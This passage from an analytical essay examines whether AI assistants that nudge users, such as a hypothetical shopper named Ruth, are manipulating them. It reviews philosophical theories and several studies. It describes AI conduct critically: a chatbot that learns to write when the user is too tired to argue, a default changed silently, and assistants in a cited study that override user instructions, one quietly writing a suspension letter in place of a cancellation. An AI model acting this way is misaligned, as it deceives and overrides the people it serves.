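Personalized AI answers part of this well. Rizzo and Whitman assume that a planner must treat everybody alike, but Ruth's assistant doesn't have to. After a few months it could notice that she buys beef only on Fridays. But with more data it would mostly learn what she does in more detail, not whether she does it by mistake or because she likes beef. In another study they cite, people valued things they bought for themselves 10 to 18 percent more, per dollar spent, than gifts. Most friends and relatives chose worse than the recipients did for themselves, though partners, and possibly grandparents,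 did not. This suggests that someone who knows a person very well can choose as well as that person would, at least for gifts like sweaters and books.

### Does it help that Ruth told the assistant?

An assistant can also ask each person what they want, which a government planner can't do for millions of people. If Ruth says she wants to eat less meat, the assistant doesn't have to guess what an ideally rational Ruth would choose. This seems to avoid Sugden's main objection.

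Rizzo and Whitman think that what people say they want is weak evidence of what they prefer. Saying "I want to save more, but I am too weak-willed" takes almost no effort, while saving means giving something up. They distinguish a desire, a favorable attitude toward something regardless of what it requires giving up, from a preference, which includes a willingness to make that sacrifice. Some people may also want to seem prudent, even to themselves, without being prudent.

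What Ruth said also depended on context. She told an assistant her goals in January, when many people make resolutions. If it had asked her on a Friday evening what would make dinner enjoyable, she might have said a burger. So a stated goal, even a written one, can depend on context as much as the behavior it is supposed to correct.

Still, a statement, unlike a purchase, can be about Ruth's own future choices. She might say in January, "On Fridays I'll want beef, and I'd like you to talk me out of it." She would then be judging between the two contexts herself, and Sugden's complaint was that Sunstein had no way to do this for Thomas. If she still agreed on Friday, with the beef in her basket, she would be like the guests who thanked Thaler. If she said that she liked being flexible about her resolutions, she would be more like Jane, and the assistant should probably drop the subject. A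 question at the meat counter is also a nudge, and its wording could affect her answer. But if Ruth gave the same answer to differently worded questions on different days, that answer would be hard to dismiss as a product of the context.

Rizzo and Whitman trust what people choose more than what they say, and this includes choices people make to restrain themselves. They describe a worker who tends to drink away his pay at a bar on the way home. If he starts taking another route, or asks his employer to pay his wages into a bank account, he reveals that he has a problem and what he is willing to do about it. They say the only way to find out whether he would welcome more help is to offer it and see if he accepts. Ruth makes this kind of choice in version A, where she sets the meat-free default herself, but the app doesn't offer her that choice in version B.

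A libertarian paternalist would reply that people like Edna put off this kind of step, so waiting for them to act leaves the outcome to inertia. That reply is strong for a pension plan that employees have to seek out, but weaker for an assistant that Ruth talks to every day, because the assistant could ask whether she wants the default and set it as soon as she agrees.

### Dignity and the value of choosing badly

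Some people would object to nudges even if the nudger knew exactly what they wanted. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron did so in a review of one of Sunstein's books, which In Due Course's *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism* quotes. Waldron complains that nudging doesn't teach him to stop using a bad rule of thumb, and writes, "I wish, though, that I could be made a better chooser." If he is too lazy to think about his pension, automatic enrollment uses his laziness and leaves him as lazy as before. He admits that the nudgers are trying to serve his ends, but he objects to their treating his choosing as a mere means to those ends.

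In his blog post, the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that this gives too much importance to what goes on inside a person's head. Someone who leaves papers against the front door so that he'll trip over them in the morning governs himself well without improving his memory. So does someone who keeps no junk food at home because he knows he is too lazy to go out for it. People also ask their partners to supply willpower they lack. Heath judges an influence by whether the person would endorse it. One of his readers replied that what people would endorse is not the same as what they do endorse, and that enlisting a loved one is different from having a government arrange the help on its own initiative. Ruth setting a default herself differs from her app setting it for her in the same way.

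Sunstein answers that people keep their agency as long as they are free to refuse, and that critics should look at particular nudges instead of nudging in general. A text message about an unpaid bill doesn't seem to take away anyone's dignity. Waldron's complaint has more force against a default that works because Ruth doesn't notice it. Heath also doubts that a government could train most people to choose even as well as Waldron, an Oxford professor who presumably has more self-control than most. An AI assistant could make such training more realistic, since it could spend ten minutes explaining pensions to Ruth, but it would have to try to teach her, not just enroll her.

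John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for leaving people free to choose, and AI affects them differently. The first is that each person knows her own circumstances far better than outsiders do. The second is that people develop judgment only by using it, much as they develop muscles. In its reply to Sunstein, Cosmos Institute accepts that an AI system may come to know someone's spending, medical history and habitual mistakes better than she does. That would undermine Mill's first reason, but it wouldn't by itself justify steering her. His second reason would still stand, because an AI system that makes the right choice for her doesn't give her any practice in choosing.

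On this view, choosing can be worthwhile even when the choice is poor. Ruth may learn what she cares about in a car by buying the wrong one. Some economists add that people value taking part in a decision for its own sake. *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* accepts much of Sugden's critique but argues that he considers only the opportunities people have. Following the economist Amartya Sen, it argues that people also care about how a choice comes about, because they value a sense of agency.

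A little evidence supports the comparison with muscles. Rizzo and Whitman cite an experiment in which people who practiced self-control for two weeks then showed more of it in an unrelated area, and those who started with the least gained the most. The experiment was short, and it doesn't show that a meat-free default would weaken anyone. The argument also applies better to decisions that people make often and get quick feedback on. Ruth buys groceries every week and soon finds out whether she liked dinner, so she can learn from her mistakes. But she may choose a pension plan only once and discover thirty years later that she chose badly, when it's too late to use what she learned. Thaler and Sunstein think nudges help most with rare, difficult decisions like this, and Mill's second reason gives little ground for disagreeing.

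Sunstein's defense of choice engines in *Liberal AI* relies on the user's freedom to refuse. Cosmos Institute thinks this confuses having options with deciding for oneself what is worth wanting. The better the engine gets, the more sensible it is for the user to defer to it, and the less able she becomes to tell when she shouldn't. After years of good advice, she might not notice if the company behind the engine began to steer her for its own benefit, and then being able to refuse with one tap would do little to protect her.

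## What makes an influence manipulative

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that wrongly bypasses, subverts or neglects a person's reasoning. It differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which relies on force or threats. People can be manipulated even when they are free to refuse, as when a parent buys a new phone to end a teenager's nagging. So the fact that Ruth can undo her app's default with one tap doesn't rule out manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what exactly defines manipulation, and their theories differ on whether Ruth's app manipulates her.

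Most of them agree that manipulation can sometimes be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. So if Ruth's chatbot manipulates her, that is a reason to change it, though not necessarily a conclusive one.

### Bypassing a person's reasoning

On one view, a manipulator gets a person to act by bypassing her reasoning. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a worry of this kind about nudges in 2010. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a passage in which they accept that a default leaves people's options virtually unchanged. They argue that it still reduces people's control over their own deliberation if it pushes them toward one option by some means other than rational persuasion. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality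 of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes their claim that, on the face of it, attempts to undermine this control threaten liberty as much as overt coercion does.

The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson defines manipulation as influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, similarly defines it as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Subliminal advertising is the best example in support of this approach. If it worked as people imagine, a message that viewers never consciously saw would change what they bought without involving their judgment.

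It is hard to decide how literally to take "bypass". A strict reading excludes guilt trips, because someone being guilt-tripped still thinks about what to do. A looser reading that covers every non-rational influence includes too much. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression, although one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he'd be like to work with. Few people would call that manipulation. Sunstein admits that his definition is a little too broad, because talking down to people also fails to respect their capacity to choose.

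Sunstein thinks a default that works through inertia isn't manipulative as long as its designer hides nothing and opting out is easy, partly because some default is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to the point about unavoidability. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Sunstein's defense therefore depends mostly on the condition that the designer hides nothing, and version B, where the app changes the default without telling Ruth, doesn't meet it.

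### Hidden influence

Others make hiding the central feature. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. (The philosopher Luc Bovens has proposed a related test for nudges, that a watchful person should be able to spot each one.)

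This theory fits many fears about personal data. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or overwhelmed. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them. If it had, a teenager might have known she was looking at an advertisement but had no way to tell why it appeared at that moment.

Susser and colleagues also use their theory to distinguish between nudges. They say a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is in plain view and encourages people to slow down and think. They call placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative", because it uses a bias that diners don't notice, though they allow that its benefits might justify it.

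Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that plenty of manipulation is done openly. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another example, from Moti Gorin, an employee openly tries to get a rival for promotion, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again.

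Susser and colleagues suspect that people who do this openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. They say that once the target knows about the influence, she can take it into account like any other. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it's not convincing for the recovering alcoholic, who may know exactly what the colleague is doing and still take the drink.

Klenk still sees why the theory that manipulation must be hidden is attractive. If manipulation can be open, it's hard to say what is wrong with it when the target goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion when she doesn't. Hiddenness gives a simple way to tell manipulation from coercion, so anyone who drops that requirement needs another way to distinguish them.

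### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed in a 1996 paper that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by settling on something that matters less to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account. It best fits Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and makes him jealous when she has done nothing to warrant it.

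An advantage of this theory is that not every appeal to emotion counts as manipulation. Sunstein describes a girl who cries when her mother says she can't come to the school play. The girl is manipulating her mother if she is faking the tears, but if they are real, her mother learns something from them that she ought to consider.

Nagging and peer pressure are harder to explain, because they can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. Some philosophers count certain kinds of pressure as manipulation too, such as when a doctor makes it clear that she'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug. In 2025 Noggle tried to cover both kinds of manipulation with his Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Giving in to pressure against your better judgment counts as a mistake. A hypernudge that keeps prompting Ruth until she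 complies could be manipulative in this way even if every prompt is true.

Noggle's 1996 version also makes it hard to call Mike manipulative, because it uses the influencer's own standards for what someone should feel, and Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel guilty. Sunstein prefers an objective standard, based on how guilty she really should feel.

Barnhill's definition resembles Noggle's but adds that the target falls short "in ways typically not in her self-interest". Sunstein objects that people can be manipulated for their own good, for instance into not smoking. He also objects to Noggle's Mistake Account, because a doctor can manipulate a patient into having an operation she needs. He grants that his view and Noggle's would be closer if "mistake" included a faulty way of reaching the right decision.

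### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator uses a method that gets someone to do what he wants, without caring whether it shows her any reason to do it. He may hide the method or use it openly.

Klenk's theory works best for influence that nobody planned in detail. A company's software might try hundreds of notifications and keep those that bring customers back. Nobody at the company needs to intend any deception, and some of the notifications it keeps may be informative. On this view, the company is still manipulating its customers, because it would have kept the notifications whether or not they were informative.

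But the man in the good suit may be careless in this sense too, if he wears it because suits work and never asks whether it gives anyone a reason to hire him. Mike poses the opposite problem. Klenk uses him as an example of a manipulator, but Mike believes that his fear is a real reason for Janice to stay at home, and he wants her to see it. That makes him overbearing, but not obviously careless.

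### What the theories imply for Ruth

The table applies each theory to the four versions of Ruth's case. Some verdicts depend on details that the versions leave open.

| Theory | A: Ruth sets the default | B: The app sets it silently | C: The chatbot writes at 11 p.m. | D: The employer's chatbot writes by day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing reason | No | Yes | Yes | No, if it gives honest reasons |
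| Hidden influence | No | Probably | Yes | No, unless it exploits a weakness |
| Faulty states | No | Only if it misleads her | Only if the guilt is excessive or she gives in against her better judgment | Only if it misleads her |
| Carelessness | No | Yes, if the app chose it only because it works | Yes | Depends on how it chooses its messages |

Version A passes on every theory, because Ruth knows what the default does and chose it for reasons of her own.

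In version B the default works because Ruth doesn't think about it, and the app does nothing to make her think. That is enough to count as manipulation on the bypassing view. The verdict is less clear on the hidden-influence view, because if the default appears plainly in her settings, she could find it by looking, and it may not be hidden in the required sense. Noggle's theory is the most lenient, since failing to notice a default isn't in itself a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. But if she thinks she is seeing the same list of products as last week, the app has given her a false belief.

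In version C, the chatbot asks its question openly and mentions one of Ruth's own reasons, but she can't see why the question arrives at eleven at night. The system chose that hour because she is too tired to argue, so the question is manipulative on the bypassing, hidden-influence and carelessness views. On Noggle's theory, the hour matters less than her guilt. If she ought to feel somewhat bad about the beef, and feels only that bad, the chatbot may not have manipulated her.

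Version D looks surprisingly acceptable under these definitions, given that the employer is acting to save money and never asked Ruth. The definitions are mostly about how an influence works, so they give little weight to who benefits. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to who benefits. The paper reports on a March 2026 workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed AI agents. It compares an agent that nudges someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk with one that does so mainly to satisfy an insurer. The paper calls the first supportive and says the second may be exploitative manipulation. If that is right, the employer's chatbot could be manipulative even if everything it tells Ruth is true and relevant.

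### Why they disagree about kind intentions

Suppose the chatbot in version C works, and by June Ruth eats less meat and is pleased about it. This makes no difference to the bypassing view, which is about how she came to change, or to the hidden-influence view, which is about what she could have known. It can matter to the other two. If Ruth's new concern about beef is accurate and in proportion, it may not be faulty under Noggle's theory. The chatbot wouldn't be careless if its makers had tried to show her good reasons, though its timing suggests that they hadn't.

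Barnhill's self-interest clause has the odd result that the same tactic might count as manipulation for one of Ruth's goals but not for another. If the chatbot makes her feel too guilty about her savings, that probably serves her interests, so it might not count. Using the same words at the same hour to make her feel too guilty about the climate might count, because that mainly serves other people. It seems better to treat the tactic as the same in both cases and to count the benefit separately, as Sunstein does.

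Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and that this can happen even when people do the right thing, if they do it for the wrong reason. The climate gives Ruth a reason to buy lentils, but if she buys them at eleven at night to make the chatbot stop, she isn't acting on that reason. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, likewise warns that AI persuasion with good aims, such as healthier behavior, can use manipulative means.

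### Using one bias against another

The hardest case for all these theories is a message that uses one of Ruth's biases to cancel another. Suppose present bias is about to make her miss her monthly savings target. To change her mind, her assistant uses her loss aversion by describing the later benefit as something she will lose.

Some invented numbers show what this can do. Meeting the target means putting aside $100 today. Thinking calmly, Ruth would do it whenever the later benefit, B, was worth more than $100 to her. Present bias makes her count later benefits at 70 percent of their value, so she saves only if

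0.7 × B > 100, which means B > 143

She therefore skips deposits that would have been worth between $100 and $143 to her. Now suppose the loss message doubles the weight she gives to B:

2 × 0.7 × B > 100, which means B > 71

Ruth makes the deposits she was wrongly skipping, but she also makes deposits worth only $71 to $100, which she would turn down when calm. The biases cancel exactly only if the message multiplies the weight of B by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An assistant that knew Ruth very well might find wording of about that strength, but one rewarded for larger deposits would have no reason to limit its wording to that strength.

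Sunstein thinks there is a good argument that loss messages of this kind aren't manipulative, because people can still work out the overall effects. By contrast, he considers it at least mildly manipulative for a doctor to say that a drug will halve a patient's yearly risk of a stroke when the risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The difference seems to be that the doctor leaves out the figure the patient needs, whereas "you will lose $120" gives Ruth the amount. The message should also tell her when she would lose it, since she is misjudging the delay.

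However, Sunstein calls it manipulative when banks urge customers not to "lose" an expensive overdraft service, partly because the customers end up worse off. This reason fits awkwardly with his objection to Barnhill, which was that manipulation doesn't have to harm anyone. It would be more consistent to say that both messages use loss aversion in the same way and that the savings message is easier to justify.

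Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge exploits a weakness or is meant to correct one, but the loss message does both. For them, the answer probably depends on whether Ruth can tell how the message is influencing her. Noggle points out that making people more afraid of a danger they have underestimated doesn't seem manipulative. This supports the assistant's choice of wording when B is $120, because the message then brings Ruth's feelings closer to what is at stake. When B is $80, the same wording leads her into a mistake. So on the Mistake Account, whether the message is manipulative can depend on the size of the benefit. For Klenk, it would matter whether the assistant chose the wording to make Ruth notice a real cost that she tends to ignore or because it raised deposits in a test.

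The best defense of such messages is that they draw Ruth's attention to something true that present bias makes her neglect. A realistic monthly budget for her at seventy would do that, and might worry her. Appealing to loss aversion is less precise, because it makes her give more weight to anything described as a loss, whether or not she has been neglecting it. It can also distort her decision if she isn't present-biased, or if another bias was already offsetting her present bias, as in Rizzo and Whitman's example. If a plain reminder of her plan works about as well, the assistant has little justification for using the loss message.

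### Does it matter that the goal is hers?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. Most people would probably forgive him, and might say he supported her autonomy. Yet it also seems he should have chosen an honest way of helping if he had one. On this view, serving Tonya's own goal makes the manipulation less wrong but doesn't make it fine.

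Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could say that Irving did nothing wrong. Or she could say that he reduced Tonya's autonomy for an evening but increased it overall, which would explain why people have mixed feelings about the case.

Renzo thinks manipulating someone still wrongs her when it steers her toward her own goal. The manipulator takes an interest in her happiness, but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes, and in this case the end is that you reach your goal. This describes version C well. In January Ruth wanted to eat less meat, but she never gave up the right to make an exception on a Friday.

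Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes Kantian objections, which are about respect for persons, from welfarist ones, which are about how well people's lives go. The welfarist objection is that a manipulator replaces the choice of someone who probably knows her own situation with that of an outsider who probably doesn't. A stated goal weakens this objection, because Ruth has told the chatbot something important about what she wants. It doesn't weaken the Kantian objection, which is about how the chatbot treats her.

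Sophie Gibert rejects both explanations. She argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it is because it violates some other right. On her view, the question about version B is whether Ruth has a right that nobody change her settings without asking her. That may be easier to answer than whether a default bypasses her reason.

The most plausible view seems to be that manipulating someone is less wrong when it serves their own goal, but how much less should depend on the stakes and the influencer's alternatives. Irving is trying to keep Tonya away from someone who abuses her, and he may have run out of arguments. Ruth's assistant is dealing only with ground beef, and it could simply ask her about it at lunchtime.

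### Agreeing to a goal and agreeing to a method

Sunstein compares helpful steering to a GPS device, but a GPS device doesn't use guilt to influence the driver. Ruth said she wanted to eat less meat, but she didn't agree to a silent default or to questions at eleven at night, and it would be a stretch to infer that agreement from her goal.

Suppose she tells the chatbot in version C that it may make her feel guilty about beef, even late in the evening when she is tired. On the hidden-influence view, the chatbot is then no longer manipulative, because she knows what it is doing and why. Sunstein's definition probably wouldn't count it as manipulative either, since the messages carry out a choice she made on reflection. But her permission doesn't guarantee that the guilt will be proportionate, so on Noggle's theory the chatbot could still manipulate her. Her permission would then be a reason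 to excuse the manipulation.

Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent isn't valid if someone manipulated her into giving it. By the same reasoning, if the chatbot has learned that the user agrees to most things at a certain hour, it shouldn't ask her then for permission to use guilt.

It's also hard to consent in advance to a tactic the software hasn't discovered yet. Jenkins and colleagues note that most consent systems treat consent as a single event with a stated purpose, while an AI agent may take many steps the user didn't foresee. Asking before every step wouldn't work either, because people would click through the requests as they do with cookie banners. As one option, they describe an agent that learns what the user expects and asks only before doing something else, though they say nobody knows where to set the threshold. Ruth's assistant might send recipes without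 asking, but check with her before changing a default or trying for the first time to make her feel guilty.

### Can software manipulate anyone?

The chatbot's developers told it to reduce how much meat Ruth buys, and it learned by trial and error to write to her at eleven, so perhaps nobody chose that hour. Whether the chatbot can manipulate her in that case depends on how much intention manipulation requires.

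Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition, and so does Wilkinson. Noggle's 1996 theory concerns attempts, which also seem to require someone who is trying. On these views, version C is manipulation only if a person with the right intention is responsible for it, such as a developer who told the software to look for weak moments. Some of Sunstein's definitions require an intention to affect thought or action, and others don't. Barnhill's definition mentions only the effect on the target, and the Mistake Account can apply to any influence that works by causing mistakes.

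Marcia Baron argues for a lower standard, under which a person manipulates if she aims to get someone else to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. The chatbot's developers could meet that standard even if they never thought about Ruth's evenings.

On Klenk's theory, influence is manipulative when it lacks concern for reasons. Software isn't concerned about anything itself, but developers can build this concern into its design, for example with a component that rejects a message unless it gives the user an accurate and relevant reason. The theory therefore doesn't make all software manipulative. If the developers of version C included no such check and measured only how much beef Ruth bought, the chatbot's influence was careless in Klenk's sense.

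Some philosophers would rather change how we use the word "manipulation". Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, describe a chapter by Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggesting that we could talk as if machines manipulate us, even if they don't literally do so. Another chapter in the book, by Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, treats manipulation by systems that maximize engagement as something like collective action, which can't be traced to any one person's intentions. This would make it harder to say whom to blame, though Ruth is just as tired at eleven whether a person or a program picked the hour.

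### The missing test

According to the encyclopedia entry, revised in March 2026, there is no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that current frameworks can't reliably distinguish between beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by AI agents.

Shlomo Cohen thinks no exact definition of manipulation is possible. He argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another in different ways and to different degrees, and that no sharp line separates them from other influences. Sunstein also doubts that one definition can cover every case, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for writing law.

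Barnhill suggests asking what worries people when they call something manipulative, and whether they are right to worry. Sunstein reproduces a slightly revised list of her questions, including whether the influence is hidden, whether it plays on a weakness, whether it fails to engage people in reflection when the situation calls for it, and whether it causes emotions that don't fit the circumstances.

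For version C, these questions are more useful than a verdict. The chatbot hides the reason for its timing from Ruth, which it could fix by telling her. It also plays on her tiredness and leaves her little chance to reflect, which it could fix by writing at noon. These changes would not settle whether the guilt fits the circumstances, which depends on how much a person who cares about the climate should blame herself for buying ground beef.

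## The case for letting people design their own steering

In version A, Ruth makes meat-free products her own default, which isn't manipulation under any theory. Based on cases like this, some behavioral scientists think steering is legitimate when people design it for themselves. A person might learn to make better decisions, rearrange her surroundings, or commit to a choice in advance, and an AI assistant could help with each.

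### Teaching a skill

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish boosts, which are meant to improve people's skill at deciding, from nudges, which change their behavior directly. A boost needs the learner's cooperation, so its purpose has to be clear to her. Afterward, she can use the skill for her own ends or ignore it.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare Save More Tomorrow, which relies on inertia, with a hypothetical savings boost. The boost would teach rules of thumb, such as splitting money equally among the available funds, and help people feel connected to their future selves. Some evidence supports both parts. Small-business owners who learned simple rules, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers, gained more than those who took a standard accounting course. People who interacted with digitally aged images of themselves became more willing to wait for money.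 Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff don't claim that their boost would raise saving more than Save More Tomorrow does.

They also suggest checking what happens when the intervention ends. If people go back to their old behavior, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. In one study, people who learned to turn probabilities into frequencies, such as 1.5 percent into "3 in 200," still had the skill 15 weeks later.

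An assistant could teach Ruth to make if-then plans, as the chatbots in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) try to do. Her first plan might be "If I'm too tired to cook, I'll heat up the lentil soup in the freezer." If the teaching works, she will soon write such plans without the assistant.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began inside the British government, tested whether a chatbot could reduce people's biases and whether the improvement would last. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to four groups. The first group had no AI. The second could consult a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to message it before answering each question. The fourth also had to message a chatbot, but BIT had told this one to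 prompt reflection rather than give answers.

In each scenario, half the participants saw a version designed to trigger a bias:

- Sunk cost: they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard of a better room for free. Some had already paid $300 for the hotel, others only $30.
- Outcome bias: a taxi driver took the route with fewer delays, and the passenger either caught or missed a flight. Participants chose the next route.
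- Anchoring: they guessed how many babies are born in the US each day, after comparing the figure with either 100 or 50,000.
- Decoy: a magazine offered a cheap online subscription and an expensive bundle. Some participants also saw a print-only option that cost as much as the bundle.

A fifth scenario was about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by shoving a man in front of it.

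| Effect measured | No AI | Optional chatbot | Required chatbot | Reflective chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost: extra people keeping the hotel | 29 points | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias: extra people switching to the worse route | 32 points | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring: shift in the median guess | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
| Decoy: drop in people choosing the cheap option | 10 points | 18* | 30* | 17 |
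| Train: gap between approving the switch and the shove | 71 points | 66 | 67 | 56* |
| Participants who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI. The required chatbot greatly reduced three biases but made the decoy effect worse. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot could point out that the decoy pushes people toward the bundle and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. A better model might not make that mistake.

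The reflective chatbot had a significant effect only on the train scenario, where people judged the two cases more alike. That isn't clearly an improvement. BIT notes that Kantian ethics gives a reason to treat them differently. BIT then took the chatbots away and gave everyone new decoy and sunk-cost problems. The groups did not differ significantly, so BIT found no sign of a lasting boost. But the whole survey took most people less than ten minutes, which is little time to learn a skill.

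The dropout rates make all these results less certain. The chatbot took up to ten seconds to reply, and many people gave up. Those who finished were younger on average, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

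### Nudging oneself

Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, argue that people can use many nudges on themselves if someone explains how they work. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, where it hardens, so they have to wait before spreading it. In another example, which could describe Ruth, a woman who worries about the climate finds it hard to change her diet, so she puts a chart of the emissions from different protein sources on her refrigerator. Reijula and Hertwig offer these as illustrations and haven't tested them.

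A self-nudge can use the same inertia as an employer's default, but the person who sets it knows what it is for. Reijula and Hertwig want people to know what the problem is, what the self-nudge is, why it should work, how to set it up, and what benefits and side effects to expect. One possible side effect is that someone who has resisted peanuts feels entitled to another glass of wine.

Ruth's assistant could briefly explain that people tend to keep whatever is already in their basket, ask whether she would like hers to start with her usual vegetarian dinners, and set that up if she agrees. This takes her about as little effort as version B, but she makes the decision.

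### Binding a later self

Precommitment goes further, because a person makes it hard for herself to back out later. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of pregnant women who ask hospital staff not to have nitrous oxide available during labor, because they expect to want it then. A modern version is a savings lock, which blocks withdrawals from an account until a date the saver has chosen.

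*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people reported giving in to 76 percent of temptations to use media, compared with about 30 percent for alcohol. The paper describes a trade-off in how strict app limits should be. Apple's Screen Time lets users tap "Ignore Limit", and they often do. Software with no override works better while people use it, but many get frustrated and give it up. Users of another tool, HabitLab, tended to start with demanding restrictions and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the harder ones.

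Part of the frustration comes from limits that block too much. Someone who needs YouTube for a programming lesson has to switch off the whole block, which also brings back the entertainment. An AI assistant could enforce a limit more precisely by closing Ruth's feed after thirty minutes but letting her answer a message from her sister.

### What a valid authorization needs

In January Ruth stated a goal but didn't agree to a method. She would be the author of the steering if she had said something like this:

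> Until the end of June, fill my basket with vegetarian dinners from Monday to Thursday. You can remind me once before I shop. Don't message me after nine, and don't try to make me feel guilty. If I cancel, stop the next morning.

The goal has to be specific, or an assistant will fill in the details itself. "Eat less meat" could mean no beef on weekdays or no meat at all. Setting a limit isn't enough. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested AI shopping agents with a spending ceiling. Under the more permissive instructions, they went ahead with 91 to 99 percent of purchases, and the rate showed no clear drop as the price approached the ceiling. They also bought things the user was supposed to dislike. In 60 percent of the purchases they made on weak evidence, the model had flagged the evidence as missing or conflicting.

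She should also say which methods the assistant may and may not use, as she does in this example by allowing one reminder and ruling out guilt. The assistant then has to ask her before trying anything else.

Without an expiry date, a default that Ruth chose in January could still be running three years later only because she never got around to changing it, and it would be hard to call that her decision. Renewing it should require her to agree again.

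Finally, Ruth needs a way to revoke the arrangement, and she should know how quickly it works. A self-nudge can end with one tap. A precommitment would be useless if she could end it that easily, but she should still be able to get out within a reasonable time.

A working system already comes close to these conditions. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that asks computer users what they intend to do, followed by up to two clarifying questions. It then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a dismissible notice when the user seems to have drifted. The user's permission covers one session and ends when she presses stop. In a three-week trial with 22 people, users were off task 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent with a simple reminder. A language model judged what counted as off task, so the exact figures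 deserve some caution. Users also complained that there were too many notifications and that some were mistaken.

### When the evening cancels the morning

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant at breakfast to close her feed at ten that night, then at ten tells it to leave the feed open. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, the limit won't help her when she needs it. But it would be worse for the assistant to decide for itself which instruction reflects what she really wants.

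*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows how that can go wrong. In one test, AI models spent ten rounds discussing a dismissed employee with a simulated executive, who then asked for a message that went against the position they had reached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. Yang also tested five models without the earlier conversation, and they always complied.

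Yang also had 360 people take part in an imaginary investment and tell a scripted assistant to write a letter canceling it. In one group, the assistant wrote the letter as asked, and 88.3 percent sent it. In another, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change, and 75 percent (45 people) sent it. Of those, 11 said afterward that they still wanted to cancel. On average, people in the second group did not think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than people in the first group did.

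These assistants acted on what a user had said before, without permission to hold her to it. Yang contrasts them with a programmer's assistant. The programmer wanted to learn, so at the start of a project he told it not to write complete code. When he later asked for a complete piece, it refused, and he was delighted. So the assistant should hold Ruth to the morning's instruction only if she asked it to, under a rule she chose in advance. She could choose from at least three rules.

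With a confirmation step, the assistant asks "Are you sure?" and then obeys. This leaves the evening Ruth in charge, but the question itself can affect what she does. In Yang's experiment, some participants first had to choose between hearing the assistant's view and going straight ahead, and only 60.7 percent of them sent the letter. Some of the rest may have changed their minds, and others may just have given up. With a nightly limit, Ruth would probably soon start tapping through the question without reading it.

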